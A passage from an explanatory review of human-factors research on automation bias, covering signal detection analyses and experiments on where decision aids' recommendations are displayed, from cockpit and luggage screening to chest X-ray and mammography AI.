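Eye-tracking data help explain why position has not solved the problem. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers whose automated aid warned them when aircraft were on course to come too close together. Controllers who missed such a conflict had looked less at the radar. This is a correlation, but it supports the idea that people miss a computer's failures partly because they stop looking. Controllers have the radar right in front of them, so inconvenience alone is a poor explanation for looking at it less.

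People do not necessarily look more often at the systems that most need checking. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues asked 96 people to monitor three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention fairly evenly among the three, although the least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable. They also detected roughly the same share of failures on each.

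The type of failure mattered more. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when the workload was high. Unlike a miss, a false alarm gives people something to check. This fits the simulator results, in which people had to notice malfunctions that the computer had failed to catch.

The closest evidence on explicit recommendations comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The oxygen or nitrogen supply could break down in nine ways, such as a leaking valve or a faulty sensor. When an alarm came on, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click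 on an icon whenever it appeared.

Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis. A third of them saw only the diagnosis, for another third the aid also listed the actions to take, and for the rest it carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

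The readings a student needed for this check were on the same screen as the diagnosis, but each was hidden until the student clicked it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer logged the clicks, so the researchers could see which readings each student had opened before deciding.

The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row. On these, students with the aid chose the right repair nearly every time, while those working alone did so about 91% of the time. Then the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid (43%) followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Similar numbers followed the wrong diagnosis with each of the three versions of the aid (six, seven and five out of 14).

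Of the 18 students who made these commission errors, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and followed it anyway. Only seven had left any of the necessary readings closed, so skipped evidence doesn't explain most of the errors. On average, students who made the error had checked about as thoroughly as those who avoided it.

While the aid was right, the students who later caught its error and those who missed it did not differ in how long they spent on each reading. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than before, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues describe one possible explanation as "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people look at the evidence without taking it in.

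The timing does not prove this, because people slow down when they notice a contradiction. The extra time may therefore be a result of noticing the error, not the reason for it. The other students' pace is also ambiguous, since a student who saw the contradiction and quickly decided that the aid was right would have much the same timing as one who never noticed it.

Manzey and colleagues studied the causes in a second experiment and concluded that all three forms of neglect can lead to commission errors. They also found that experiencing a failure affected people more than a period of reliable performance did.

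The share of errors due to each cause varies between studies. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies with a similar life-support task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked it properly, and participants who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to leave out checks. The result of 11 out of 18 shows that even trained people who know the aid can be wrong may still make a commission error after opening the evidence. Because the share varies, it is not a general estimate of how many people look at the evidence before making such an error.

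Students in the experiment also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. While the aid was reliable, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for faults that required two, and 93.1% for faults that required three or four. For the hardest faults, they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart, and they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. The drop was largest among students whose aid would carry out the repair itself. They generally opened the readings but skipped the interventions.

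The extra effort of checking therefore made students check less, but not by much in this group. As the experiment went on, they saved time mainly by no longer opening extra readings that were useful but not essential. They had several hours of training and knew exactly which readings to consult. A doctor who does not know whether a patient's old history contains anything relevant might give up sooner.

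These figures allow a rough guess at what an adjacent display could have achieved. If showing all the readings permanently beside the diagnosis had prevented this error in all seven students who had opened too few, 11 of the 42 students with an aid (26%) would still have followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, one in 14 (7%) got it wrong.

The benefit could also have been greater. Because the readings disappeared after ten seconds, students might have had to compare them from memory. An adjacent display would have removed that need and might have helped some of the 11 who had opened everything. But Manzey and colleagues did not test such a display, and participants in Duley and colleagues' study missed failures on gauges that they did not have to open or remember.

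Besides placing the readings beside the diagnosis, a designer could show what each reading should be if the diagnosis were correct. For the man with the scar, the screen might show his normal blood inflammation result next to a note that pneumonia usually raises it. E-MACS uses a similar comparison, but with the readings of a healthy engine. None of the experiments here tested this design with a wrong diagnosis. It would also work only for evidence the designers had anticipated, which might not include a line about a scar from four years ago.

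## Building the recommendation into the evidence itself

A merged display puts a recommendation as close to the evidence as possible. If an aid shows its recommendation by colouring a bar whose length a person is judging, the person has to look at the bar to read the recommendation. Merged displays should therefore reduce the commission errors that people make because they never look at the evidence.

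But a person can look at a red bar and notice only its colour. Psychologists have studied this with simple tasks in which participants decide whether a bar is short or long, and a simulated aid adds a coloured hint that is sometimes wrong. None of these aids was AI, and judging bars is very different from reading X-rays. But because the task is so simple, we can calculate how much weight the bar and the aid each deserve, and so tell whether a person who followed a wrong hint neglected the bar or made a reasonable judgment.

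### Measuring a choice between two answers

Researchers analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, a method that dates from the 1940s. Suppose a worker has to accept short bars and reject long ones, but the lengths vary so much that some bars of the long kind are shorter than some of the short kind. Two numbers describe the worker's judgments:

- **Sensitivity (d', pronounced "d-prime")** is how well the worker can tell the two kinds apart. It is the distance between the average short bar and the average long bar, divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. A d' of 0 means guessing, and a d' of 5 means almost no mistakes.
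- **The criterion** is the length at which the worker's answer changes from "short" to "long". Moving it does not change d'. With a higher criterion, the worker wrongly rejects fewer short bars but lets more long ones through.

Researchers calculate d' from a person's answers. Someone who rejects 84% of the long bars and wrongly rejects 16% of the short ones has a d' of about 2.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, extend the theory to people using an aid that gives one of two answers. A "long" answer from the aid should lower the length at which the person calls the bar "long", and a "short" answer should raise it. The person therefore has two criteria, and the right distance between them depends on how good the aid is. They should be the same if the aid is worthless, because its answer changes nothing, and infinitely far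 apart if it is perfect, which means ignoring the bar. In these terms, a person neglects the bar if they move the criterion further than the aid's reliability warrants.

The industrial engineer Joachim Meyer also distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the warning sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. Compliance and reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while a system warned them of nearby aircraft. When the system gave more false alarms, pilots complied less with its warnings but steered better. This may be because a system that rarely misses anything lets pilots stop watching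 the traffic while it is silent.

In the experiments with bars, the aid always gives an answer, so a participant who wrongly follows it always makes a commission error. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about omission errors.

### How much weight the aid deserves

This worked example uses numbers from *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, by Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett. The short bars averaged 2.2 degrees of visual angle in height and the long bars 2.8, or about 3.5 and 4.4 cm on a screen 90 cm away. The standard deviation was 0.15 degrees in an easy version of the task and 0.3 in a hard one, and the aid was right 95% of the time in both. In the version used here, short and long bars were equally common.

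Without the aid, the best criterion is halfway between the averages, at 2.5. In the easy task, the criterion is two standard deviations from each average, so 97.7% of bars fall on the correct side. In the hard task, it is one standard deviation away, so 84.1% do.

If the aid says "short", the odds that the bar is short are already 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, before the person considers its length. The person should call it long only if the length favours "long" by more than 19 to 1. For bars that vary in this way, the length at which that happens is

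criterion = 2.5 + (variance / 0.6) × ln(0.95 / 0.05)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, 0.6 is the difference between the two averages, and the logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. In the easy task, the criterion moves up by 0.11, to 2.61. In the hard task, it moves up by 0.44, to 2.94, which is longer than the average long bar. When the aid's recommendation is "long", the criterion moves down by the same amounts, to 2.39 in the easy task and 2.06 in the hard task.

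With these criteria, a person in the easy task is right 99.7% of the time when the aid is right and 89.7% of the time when it is wrong. Because the aid is right 95% of the time, the person's overall accuracy is 99.2%. In the hard task the figures are 99.3% and 31.8%, and overall accuracy is 96.0%. The table compares this ideal with three simpler strategies.

| Strategy | Easy task: correct | Easy task: wrong advice followed | Hard task: correct | Hard task: wrong advice followed |
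|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the bar alone | 97.7% | 2% | 84.1% | 16% |
| Always obey the aid | 95.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin when bar and aid disagree | 96.4% | 51% | 89.6% | 58% |
| Weight both ideally | 99.2% | 10% | 96.0% | 68% |

A person who always follows the aid and ignores the bar gets 5% of answers wrong in either task. Ideal use of both sources would lower the error rate to 0.8% in the easy task, where the bar is good evidence, but only to 4.0% in the hard task.

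By contrast, ignoring the aid loses more points in the hard task (11.9) than in the easy one (1.5). In a talk reviewing their own recent experiments, Zhang and Yang likewise report that aids helped most clearly when the task was difficult.

So a display that gets people to use the evidence helps most when the evidence is clear, like the note about the old scar, which is strong evidence against pneumonia. When a faint patch could be almost anything, a display that persuaded doctors to trust their own reading over that of a much better program would make their decisions worse.

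The table also shows that counting how often people followed wrong recommendations can be misleading. In the hard task, someone who uses both sources perfectly still follows 68% of the wrong answers, because the bar is often too ambiguous to outweigh an aid that is right 19 times out of 20. Many of these cases are not strictly conflict trials, since the evidence does not show that the aid is wrong. In the easy task, following 68% of the wrong answers would mean severely neglecting the evidence. In Skitka's flight simulator the gauges were perfect, so every wrong instruction that participants followed was an avoidable mistake. We cannot tell whether the radiologists' mistakes in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues were avoidable without knowing how clearly each film contradicted the suggested grade.

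For someone judging only by a line at 2.5, Kneeland and colleagues give different benchmarks of 96% accuracy in the easy task and 68% in the hard one. They seem to have added the share of short bars above the line to the share of long bars below it, but the two shares should be averaged because each bar is either short or long. For the line and aid together, they give 99.8% and 98.5%, assuming that a person is wrong only when both sources are. This would require the person to know which source to believe whenever the two disagree.

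Meyer and Kuchar offer a shortcut that needs only the two sensitivities:

d' of the pair = √(d'² of the person + d'² of the aid − 0.3 × d' of the person × d' of the aid)

An aid that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of bar has a d' of 3.29. The person's d' is 4 in the easy task and 2 in the hard one. The formula gives d' values of 4.8 and 3.6, or about 99.2% and 96.3% correct, close to the results of the full calculation. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study of aided detection, describes the general method for the full calculation.

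Both calculations assume that the aid's errors are unrelated to the length of the bar, so it is as likely to fail on an obvious bar as on an ambiguous one. A medical AI may well fail on the films that doctors find hard. If so, the gain from combining its opinion with the doctor's is smaller than in the table.

### What people do with a second opinion

In experiments of this kind, people usually move their criterion in the right direction after an aid's answer, but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar describe the same pattern in many older studies without aids, where people adjusted too little to how common a signal was or how serious a mistake would be. So on average, participants gave the aid too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

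This does not necessarily contradict the studies that found automation bias. Participants in detection experiments often have a single task and the evidence in front of them, whereas people in the flight and monitoring simulators had other tasks to do at the same time. The studies also score reliance differently. In our hard task, a person who follows 40% of the aid's wrong answers is giving the aid too little weight, even though 40% looks like a high rate of commission errors.

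One early experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe did find something like neglect. Participants had to detect a faint sound, and a visual cue indicated when it was likely. In most conditions they gave the cue too little weight. But when the cue was highly valid, they seemed to rely on it and pay less attention to the sound, although the sound alone was still the better guide. A good aid may therefore be more likely than a poor one to make people stop using the evidence.

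### A worthless warning that is part of the stimulus

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, tested whether it matters where a warning appears. Students classified a visual stimulus in a task that resembled running a production line, with help from an indicator that gave one of two signals. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close they were to the stimulus. In some conditions the warnings had no validity, so the best strategy was to ignore them.

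The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were. But they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, and found them particularly hard to ignore when the warning was integrated with the stimulus they were judging.

This is the most direct evidence against merged displays. It fits the proximity compatibility principle, since the students had to judge the stimulus without the warning. In the X-ray case, a doctor who knows that the program often mistakes scars for pneumonia may want to read the blood result without thinking about the verdict, but with a red bar this takes deliberate effort every time.

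A worthless warning is an extreme case, though. Most people who use an AI have good reason to consider its advice, and if they tend to give it too little weight, a display that makes the advice harder to ignore could bring them closer to the right weight. Meyer found that students also made poor use of the valid warnings. The finding about integration concerns the invalid ones, so it does not show that merging warnings with the other evidence would hurt people whose aid is usually right.

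A designer has to use the same display for good and bad advice. A program that is right 95% of the time overall may be close to useless for patients with old scars, but the bar will be just as red for those patients.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated what happens when people trust an aid more or less than they should. If the aid is half as sensitive as the person, even ideal use adds very little, and trusting it too much leaves the person worse off than working alone. Trusting it too little only loses that small benefit. If the aid is three times as sensitive as the person, trusting it too little does more harm than trusting it too much. Since merging the recommendation with the evidence seems to make it harder to ignore, merging is riskiest when the aid is weak.

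### Colouring the judged bar or a second one

Yusuke Yamani and Jason McCarley made the closest comparison between a merged display and a more separate one in *Effects of Task Difficulty and Display Format on Automation Usage Strategy* (2018). They asked participants to decide quickly whether to start production. A vertical bar showed the amount of raw material, and participants had to accept short bars and reject long ones. After a variable delay, an aid showed green to recommend accepting or red to recommend rejecting.

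In the integrated version, the vertical bar itself changed colour, while in the separate version it stayed the same and a second, horizontal bar changed colour. Both bars were in the same view, so people who looked only at the colour could still see, nearby, the vertical bar they were judging. The experiment therefore compared a merged display with an almost adjacent one, and did not test evidence in another window.

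Yamani and McCarley measured workload capacity, which compares how quickly people answer with and without an aid. In Yamani and McCarley, in *Workload Capacity*, an earlier paper on the method, they had argued that average response times mix up the influence of the person and that of the aid. Workload capacity instead uses the whole range of response times. Versions of it differ in what they assume about how people combine two sources. Kneeland and colleagues later used one of the simplest, which for any time t after the bar appears is

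C(t) = ln(share of unaided answers given by time t) / ln(share of aided answers given by time t)

It counts only correct answers. Suppose that after 0.6 seconds a person has given 60% of their answers when working alone, but only 50% with the aid. C is then ln(0.6) / ln(0.5) = −0.51 / −0.69, or 0.74. A value of 1 means that the aid made no difference to speed. A value below 1 means that people were slower with the aid, and a value above 1, called super capacity, means that they were faster.

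The measure shows whether an aid saves time, but not whether people use the evidence. Someone who copied the colour and ignored the length could answer very quickly and so have a high capacity.

Based on the proximity compatibility principle, Yamani and McCarley expected participants to perform better with the coloured bar, because they had to combine its length with the aid's answer. Performance was broadly similar with the two displays, though this depended on the difficulty of the task. Participants delayed their answers when the task was hard.

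Zinn, Yamani and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same data in *Assessment Function Analysis of Human-Automation Team Performance*, using a measure that accounts for accuracy as well as speed. They concluded that the integrated display may speed up responses, but only when the task is easy.

If that advantage is real, it is a matter of convenience. People can judge the length well without help in an easy task, so they need the aid less and would lose the most by neglecting the bar. They might answer faster because they compare length and colour efficiently or because they attend less to the length. Telling these explanations apart would require the error rates for wrong recommendations in each display.

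### Adding a line that marks the criterion

Yamani and McCarley suggested that a display might work better if it showed how the aid's answer relates to the quantity people are judging. Kneeland and colleagues followed up by drawing a horizontal line at 2.5, halfway between the average short bar and the average long one. Participants no longer had to remember what a long bar looked like, because they could see whether the bar crossed the line. The idea comes from ecological interface design, in which designers try to make the rules of a task visible on the screen.

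The experiment had four displays:

| Display | Line at 2.5 | Aid's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No support | No | None |
| Threshold alone | Yes | None |
| Automation alone | No | Colour of the bar |
| Combined support | Yes | Colour of the line |

Both versions with an aid put the colour on the bar or on a line across it, and no version used a separate display. The experiment can therefore show whether the line helps, but not whether an integrated aid is better than a separate one.

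The researchers analysed data from 56 students after excluding six for low accuracy or incomplete data. Each student practised for 800 trials without the aid and then completed 1,600 trials, half easy and half hard, using all four displays. Half the bars were long for one group, compared with about 10% for the other. The students received feedback after every answer.

Average sensitivity was 1.73 with no support, 1.81 with the line, 1.96 with the coloured bar and 2.14 with the coloured line. Kneeland and colleagues judged these differences with Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. Compared with no support, the coloured line had a factor of 68, which is strong evidence of a difference. The coloured bar had a factor of only 1.4, and the plain line had 0.7, which slightly favours no difference. The comparisons between the coloured line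 and each single support also weakly favoured no difference. The students therefore discriminated better with both kinds of help than with neither, but the experiment does not establish that adding the line to the aid worked better than the aid alone.

The students did not answer faster either. When short and long bars were equally common, they took 0.70 seconds on average with no support and 0.68 with the line, but 0.80 with the coloured bar and 0.77 with the coloured line. Workload capacity was at or below 1, and the line did not change it.

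Part of the delay may come from the experiment's design. The colour appeared at a random time after the bar, 0.68 seconds on average, so students who waited for it would have taken longer. A real system that shows its answer together with the evidence would not impose this wait.

More surprisingly, the students were only slightly more accurate with the aid. From the counts of right and wrong answers that Kneeland and colleagues report for the group with equal numbers of short and long bars, students were correct about 79–80% of the time without the aid and 82–84% with it. They could have reached 95% by copying the colour. With the line, they could also have been right 97.7% of the time in the easy task, but they were no more accurate with the line than without it, and no more accurate in the easy task than in the hard one.

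These students are very unlikely to have relied too much on the aid, because many of their answers probably came before the colour appeared. Assuming that response times are measured from the moment the bar appears, an average delay of 0.68 seconds means that the colour would still have been missing after 0.8 seconds in about three trials out of ten. The group that saw few long bars took only about half a second on average to answer, which is less than the average delay. Kneeland and colleagues still found that the aid's answers helped to predict the students' answers, so the students used it at least some of the time, though some used it much more than others.

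The group with few long bars is closer to real screening, where most patients are healthy. These students caught about 35% of the long bars with no support and 44–49% with the line, the aid or both. They had reason to be cautious about a red signal. If only one bar in ten is long, an aid that is right 95% of the time for each kind will colour 9.5 long bars and 4.5 short ones red in every hundred, so red is correct only 68% of the time. Green is correct more than 99% of the time. In Meyer's terms, an ideal user would therefore show much more reliance than compliance, although the screen doesn't show that green is more often correct than red.

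The researchers had not predicted the clearest effect. Students who started with the hard task used the aid more efficiently with whichever display they saw second, whether or not it had the line. With that display, the aid hindered them less and sometimes helped. Students who started with the easy task did not show this pattern.

Kneeland and colleagues suggest that people may settle on a strategy with the first display and carry it over to the next, where it may work better or worse. Learning could also explain part of the order effect. Either way, if an evaluation has staff use the old screen first and they do better with the new one, the order may be the reason. Kneeland and colleagues could detect this effect only because they varied the order between students.

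### Changing the form of the aid's answer

Some displays give only an aid's verdict, while others also show how strong the evidence is, which might help people decide when to overrule the aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested this in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, using images made of blue and orange dots. In each image, every dot had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other, and participants had to decide which colour was dominant. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave either its verdict alone or its verdict with an estimate of the strength of the evidence.

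Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven mathematical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. The best model weights each opinion in proportion to that judge's sensitivity. One of the poorest is the coin toss in the table above, where the person picks a side at random whenever the two disagree. The aid improved participants' performance, but their performance was closest to what the two least efficient models predict. They did about as well with the verdict alone as with the more informative version.

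The follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), tested five ways of expressing the strength of the aid's evidence over three experiments. The first two experiments used a raw value, a likelihood ratio (how much better the evidence fits one answer than the other) and a confidence rating. The third used words, alone or with a spatial scale. Performance was similar with all five formats and still well below the ideal.

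These experiments varied how the aid's answer looked, so they don't settle where it should appear. They do suggest that people doing such tasks have more trouble knowing how far to trust the aid's answer than reading it. Someone who doesn't know whether their own judgment of the dots is right 60% or 90% of the time can't work out the ideal weight to give the aid's answer, however clearly the display shows the aid's confidence. The same would be true of someone looking at a coloured bar.

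The aid's actual quality mattered more than its format. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's discrimination, while one that was right 60% of the time did not. People came closest to ideal use with the least reliable aid, but only because ideal use of that aid means almost ignoring it.

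Adding a location to a cue did help in an experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe. Participants had to decide whether there was a longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups. Some saw a visual cue that indicated only that there might be a longer line, while others saw one that also indicated the group. Participants adjusted their answers to both kinds of cue, but they benefited only from the one that gave a location. Unlike the colour of a bar, a location gives people specific evidence to inspect.

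## Marking the AI's answer on an image or scene

An overlaid display shows people where to look. The mark may be a box around a patch on an X-ray, a circle around an object in a suitcase, or an arrow in a headset. It puts the recommendation right next to the evidence, but only next to the part that the AI has picked out.

### How a mark changes a search

Searching a crowded image is slow because people often have to examine one item after another. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model of such searches:

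search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of items, T is the time it takes to examine and reject one, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. We divide by two because people find the target, on average, after examining half the items. An accurate mark cuts the search time to about a + T. With 48 items at 0.4 seconds each, people spend an average of 9.6 seconds examining items without a mark and 0.4 seconds with one.

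The mark does not shorten a, which includes the time spent checking that the marked item is the target. A person can also save some of that time by accepting the item without a close look, and will still be right whenever the mark is right.

In the model, the search ends when the person finds one target. A radiologist has to keep searching, because a film may contain a second tumour. An outline draws the eye to one area first (in the SEEV model's terms, it makes that area more salient), and a reader who has checked that area may feel finished before examining the rest of the film.

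The AI can therefore mislead the reader in two ways. It can mark something harmless, such as the old scar, which can lead to a commission error, or miss a real problem, such as the nodule behind the collarbone, which can lead to an omission error. The reader will look at a wrong mark and may see that it is wrong, but nothing prompts them to look at the unmarked nodule. Both can also happen on one film, when an outline around a harmless shadow draws the eye away from the nodule.

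### An arrow, a map and a picture

Warden and colleagues compared three cues in augmented reality, in which a headset overlays graphics on the wearer's view of a real room. They analysed data from 56 students, who sat facing 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks, arranged in a half-circle at three heights. Many of the objects looked alike. Before each trial, the student studied a picture of one object for five seconds. The student then had to find the object, look straight at it and press a button.

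Each student did 12 trials without help and 12 with each of these cues:

- **Arrow:** it pointed towards the object in the room whichever way the student turned, and became a circle when the student looked at the object.
- **Minimap:** a plan of the room seen from above, with a yellow box around the object.
- **Icon:** a picture of the object that stayed in view but did not show where the object was.

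The cues were always right for half the students. For the other half, they were misleading in two of the 12 trials with each cue (17%). In those trials, the object the students had studied was not in the room, and the arrow or minimap indicated a lookalike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. The right response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present". The experimenters had warned these students that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

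The arrow was the fastest cue and saved about ten seconds over searching without a cue. The minimap was slightly slower, because students had to translate the plan into their own view of the room. With the icon, students took longer than with no cue, but they chose more accurately than the 65% they got right without one.

| Cue | Correct choices when the cue was right | Correct choices when it was misleading |
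|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the misleading icon trials, but that appears to be the error rate. On misleading trials, students did about as badly with the minimap as with the arrow. So the most effective cue was also the one students most often followed to the wrong object. They took longer to respond when a cue was misleading, so some of them probably had doubts before choosing the lookalike.

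Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors with the arrow to automation bias, but the difference between the cues may also have another cause. On misleading trials, the icon still showed the object the student had studied, so the student could compare that picture with the lookalike. Students with the arrow had to rely on their memory of the picture. The icon served more as evidence than as a wrong recommendation, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from that.

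The harm is also hard to measure without knowing how often unaided students chose the lookalike when the real target was missing. Warden and colleagues compare the error rate on the misleading trials with the rate across all unaided trials, most of which contained the target. Students might often have chosen the lookalike on the misleading trials even without an arrow.

Although 17% of its cues were misleading, the arrow led to slightly more correct choices on average than the icon (76% versus 74%, weighting the figures in the table by how often each kind of trial occurred). If the percentages for each kind of trial stayed the same at other levels of reliability, the arrow would lead to more correct choices whenever it was right more than 77% of the time. But these averages weight all errors equally, and a soldier who fires on the wrong vehicle makes a far worse mistake than one who fails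 to find the right vehicle.

Half the cues in the headset appeared in the centre of the view and half about 13 degrees lower, and their position made no overall difference to speed or accuracy. Like the studies that moved gauges to the centre of the screen, this suggests that a short distance between the advice and the evidence is not the main obstacle.

All the misleading trials involved wrong marks. For evidence on missing marks, Warden and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens, in which soldiers searched for targets using either an arrow in a headset or a hand-held display. The cues were right 85% of the time. The arrow helped more than the hand-held display when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. Soldiers using the headset also detected fewer of the other serious threats, which no cue had marked.

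In these experiments, the researchers scripted the errors. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (2024) instead used cues from a working object-recognition model. The cues were right 88.9% of the time for one group and always right for the other. The paper reports that cueing could still shorten searches and improve performance.

### A circle or a border

Marking the location of the AI's finding should let people check it at a glance. If the verdict is in a side panel, the reader has to find what it refers to, and a reader who finds nothing can't tell whether the AI was wrong or they missed it.

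An airport screener's task shows how much this can matter. Suppose the software signals a knife in a bag, and such signals are right 80% of the time. A screener who searches the whole bag finds a knife that is there 70% of the time, but recognises 95% of knives when a circle surrounds them. The screener never sees a knife that isn't there. (All these numbers are invented.) If the screener searches the whole bag and finds nothing, the probability that it contains a knife is still

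(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 55%

If the screener looks inside a circle and sees no knife, the probability is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 17%

The circle on the image makes it much easier for the screener to discover that the software is wrong. With the plain signal, a screener who searches, finds nothing and still trusts the software is being reasonable.

Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, tested an aid that marked X-ray images of luggage with either a green circle around the suspected item or a green border around the whole image. Participants' reliance on the aid was closer to the appropriate level with the circle. A more reliable aid also helped them more than a less reliable one when it drew the circle, but only slightly more when it drew the border. Goh had expected that the circle might instead cause attentional tunnelling,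 in which people concentrate on one place and overlook the rest.

Participants with the circle spent longer inspecting the target. When Goh took the aids away, participants who had used an aid did better than those who had always worked alone, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. They had apparently learned what the targets looked like by inspecting them inside the circles.

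The tasks differed in what a person needed to reject a wrong mark, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the headset experiment. A screener who knows what a knife looks like can judge the contents of a circle by looking at them. A student who saw a lookalike in the headset also needed an accurate memory of the original object, which the arrow did not provide.

### Text, boxes and outlines on chest X-rays

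*Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) compared some of these layouts. Ten radiologists looked for lumps in the lungs on 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which contained one. They read the X-rays without AI and with three versions of a commercial program's output. The study measured their performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a random X-ray with a lump as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1.

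| What the radiologists saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text | 0.87 |
| Text and a confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, a confidence score and a mark on the film | 0.80 |

Only the text version was reliably better than no AI, but eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with the mark. Users' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a screen.

The result doesn't show that the mark did harm. The mark never appeared without the confidence score, and the AUC was slightly higher with both than with the score alone. Neither version with a score differed reliably from no AI. Tang and colleagues allowed 25 seconds for each film, which may have been too short for the fuller displays. The AUC covers all the films, so it doesn't show how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong.

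Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did test wrong advice. Radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer, and the researchers analysed the answers of five. Each radiologist read the same films four times, at least a month apart, the first time without AI. In the other three sessions, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program, appeared in the corner of the film, and the experimenter read it aloud. In the last session, a box also surrounded the suspicious area whenever the verdict was "Abnormal". The researchers had made the verdict wrong for 12 films.

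| | No AI | Verdict alone | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the verdict was wrongly "Normal" (4 films) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-up when it was wrongly "Abnormal" (8 films) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The box seemed to reduce missed cancers on four films, but those films had no box in either session because the program had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, which they could put into films without one. That may be so, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every film three times. The difference is also only two or three answers out of 20, since five radiologists read the four films.

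On the films where the program drew a box around something harmless, the box made no statistically significant difference. The rate of needless follow-up was just as low in another session without boxes, when the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would not be kept in the patient's file. Fear of contradicting a recorded result may therefore matter as much as the layout.

The mark's appearance has some effect. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) gave five trainee radiologists 249 chest X-rays with an outline, a coloured overlay or both. The trainees correctly identified 68.2% of abnormal films with the outline and 71.5% with both, and recognised normal films equally well with each version. The AI alone identified 84.6% of the abnormal films, so the trainees must have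 rejected many correct marks. A more conspicuous mark helped them because they were following the AI too little.

### Marks that appear on request

Long before these programs, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on mammograms. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a study by Alberdi and colleagues found that when CAD missed a cancer, only 21% of the readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group who read the same mammograms without it.

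Readers who see marks only when they ask for them have to search the image themselves. Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, describe a workstation built to work this way. The reader selects a place on the mammogram, and if the software has found something there, it shows its mark and a rating of how likely the finding is to be malignant.

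In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) compared showing marks on request with ordinary CAD. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once with each system. With ordinary CAD, they recorded their findings, switched on all the marks and recorded their findings again. The researchers scored how well readers located cancerous masses while raising few false alarms. The average score was 0.57 without help and 0.62 with marks on request. Ordinary CAD did not change the average score.

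Both methods had readers look at the mammogram before seeing the marks, so an independent first look alone does not explain the benefit. With marks on request, readers saw the software's assessment only of places they already suspected. Not having to dismiss a series of wrong marks elsewhere may have made them take the remaining ones more seriously.

On-demand CAD only helps when the reader has noticed an abnormality and isn't sure what it is. Someone who never looks at a nodule behind the collarbone will not ask about it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that the researchers acknowledged that most radiologists find ordinary CAD helpful for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. These specks are easy to overlook, and the software was good at finding them.

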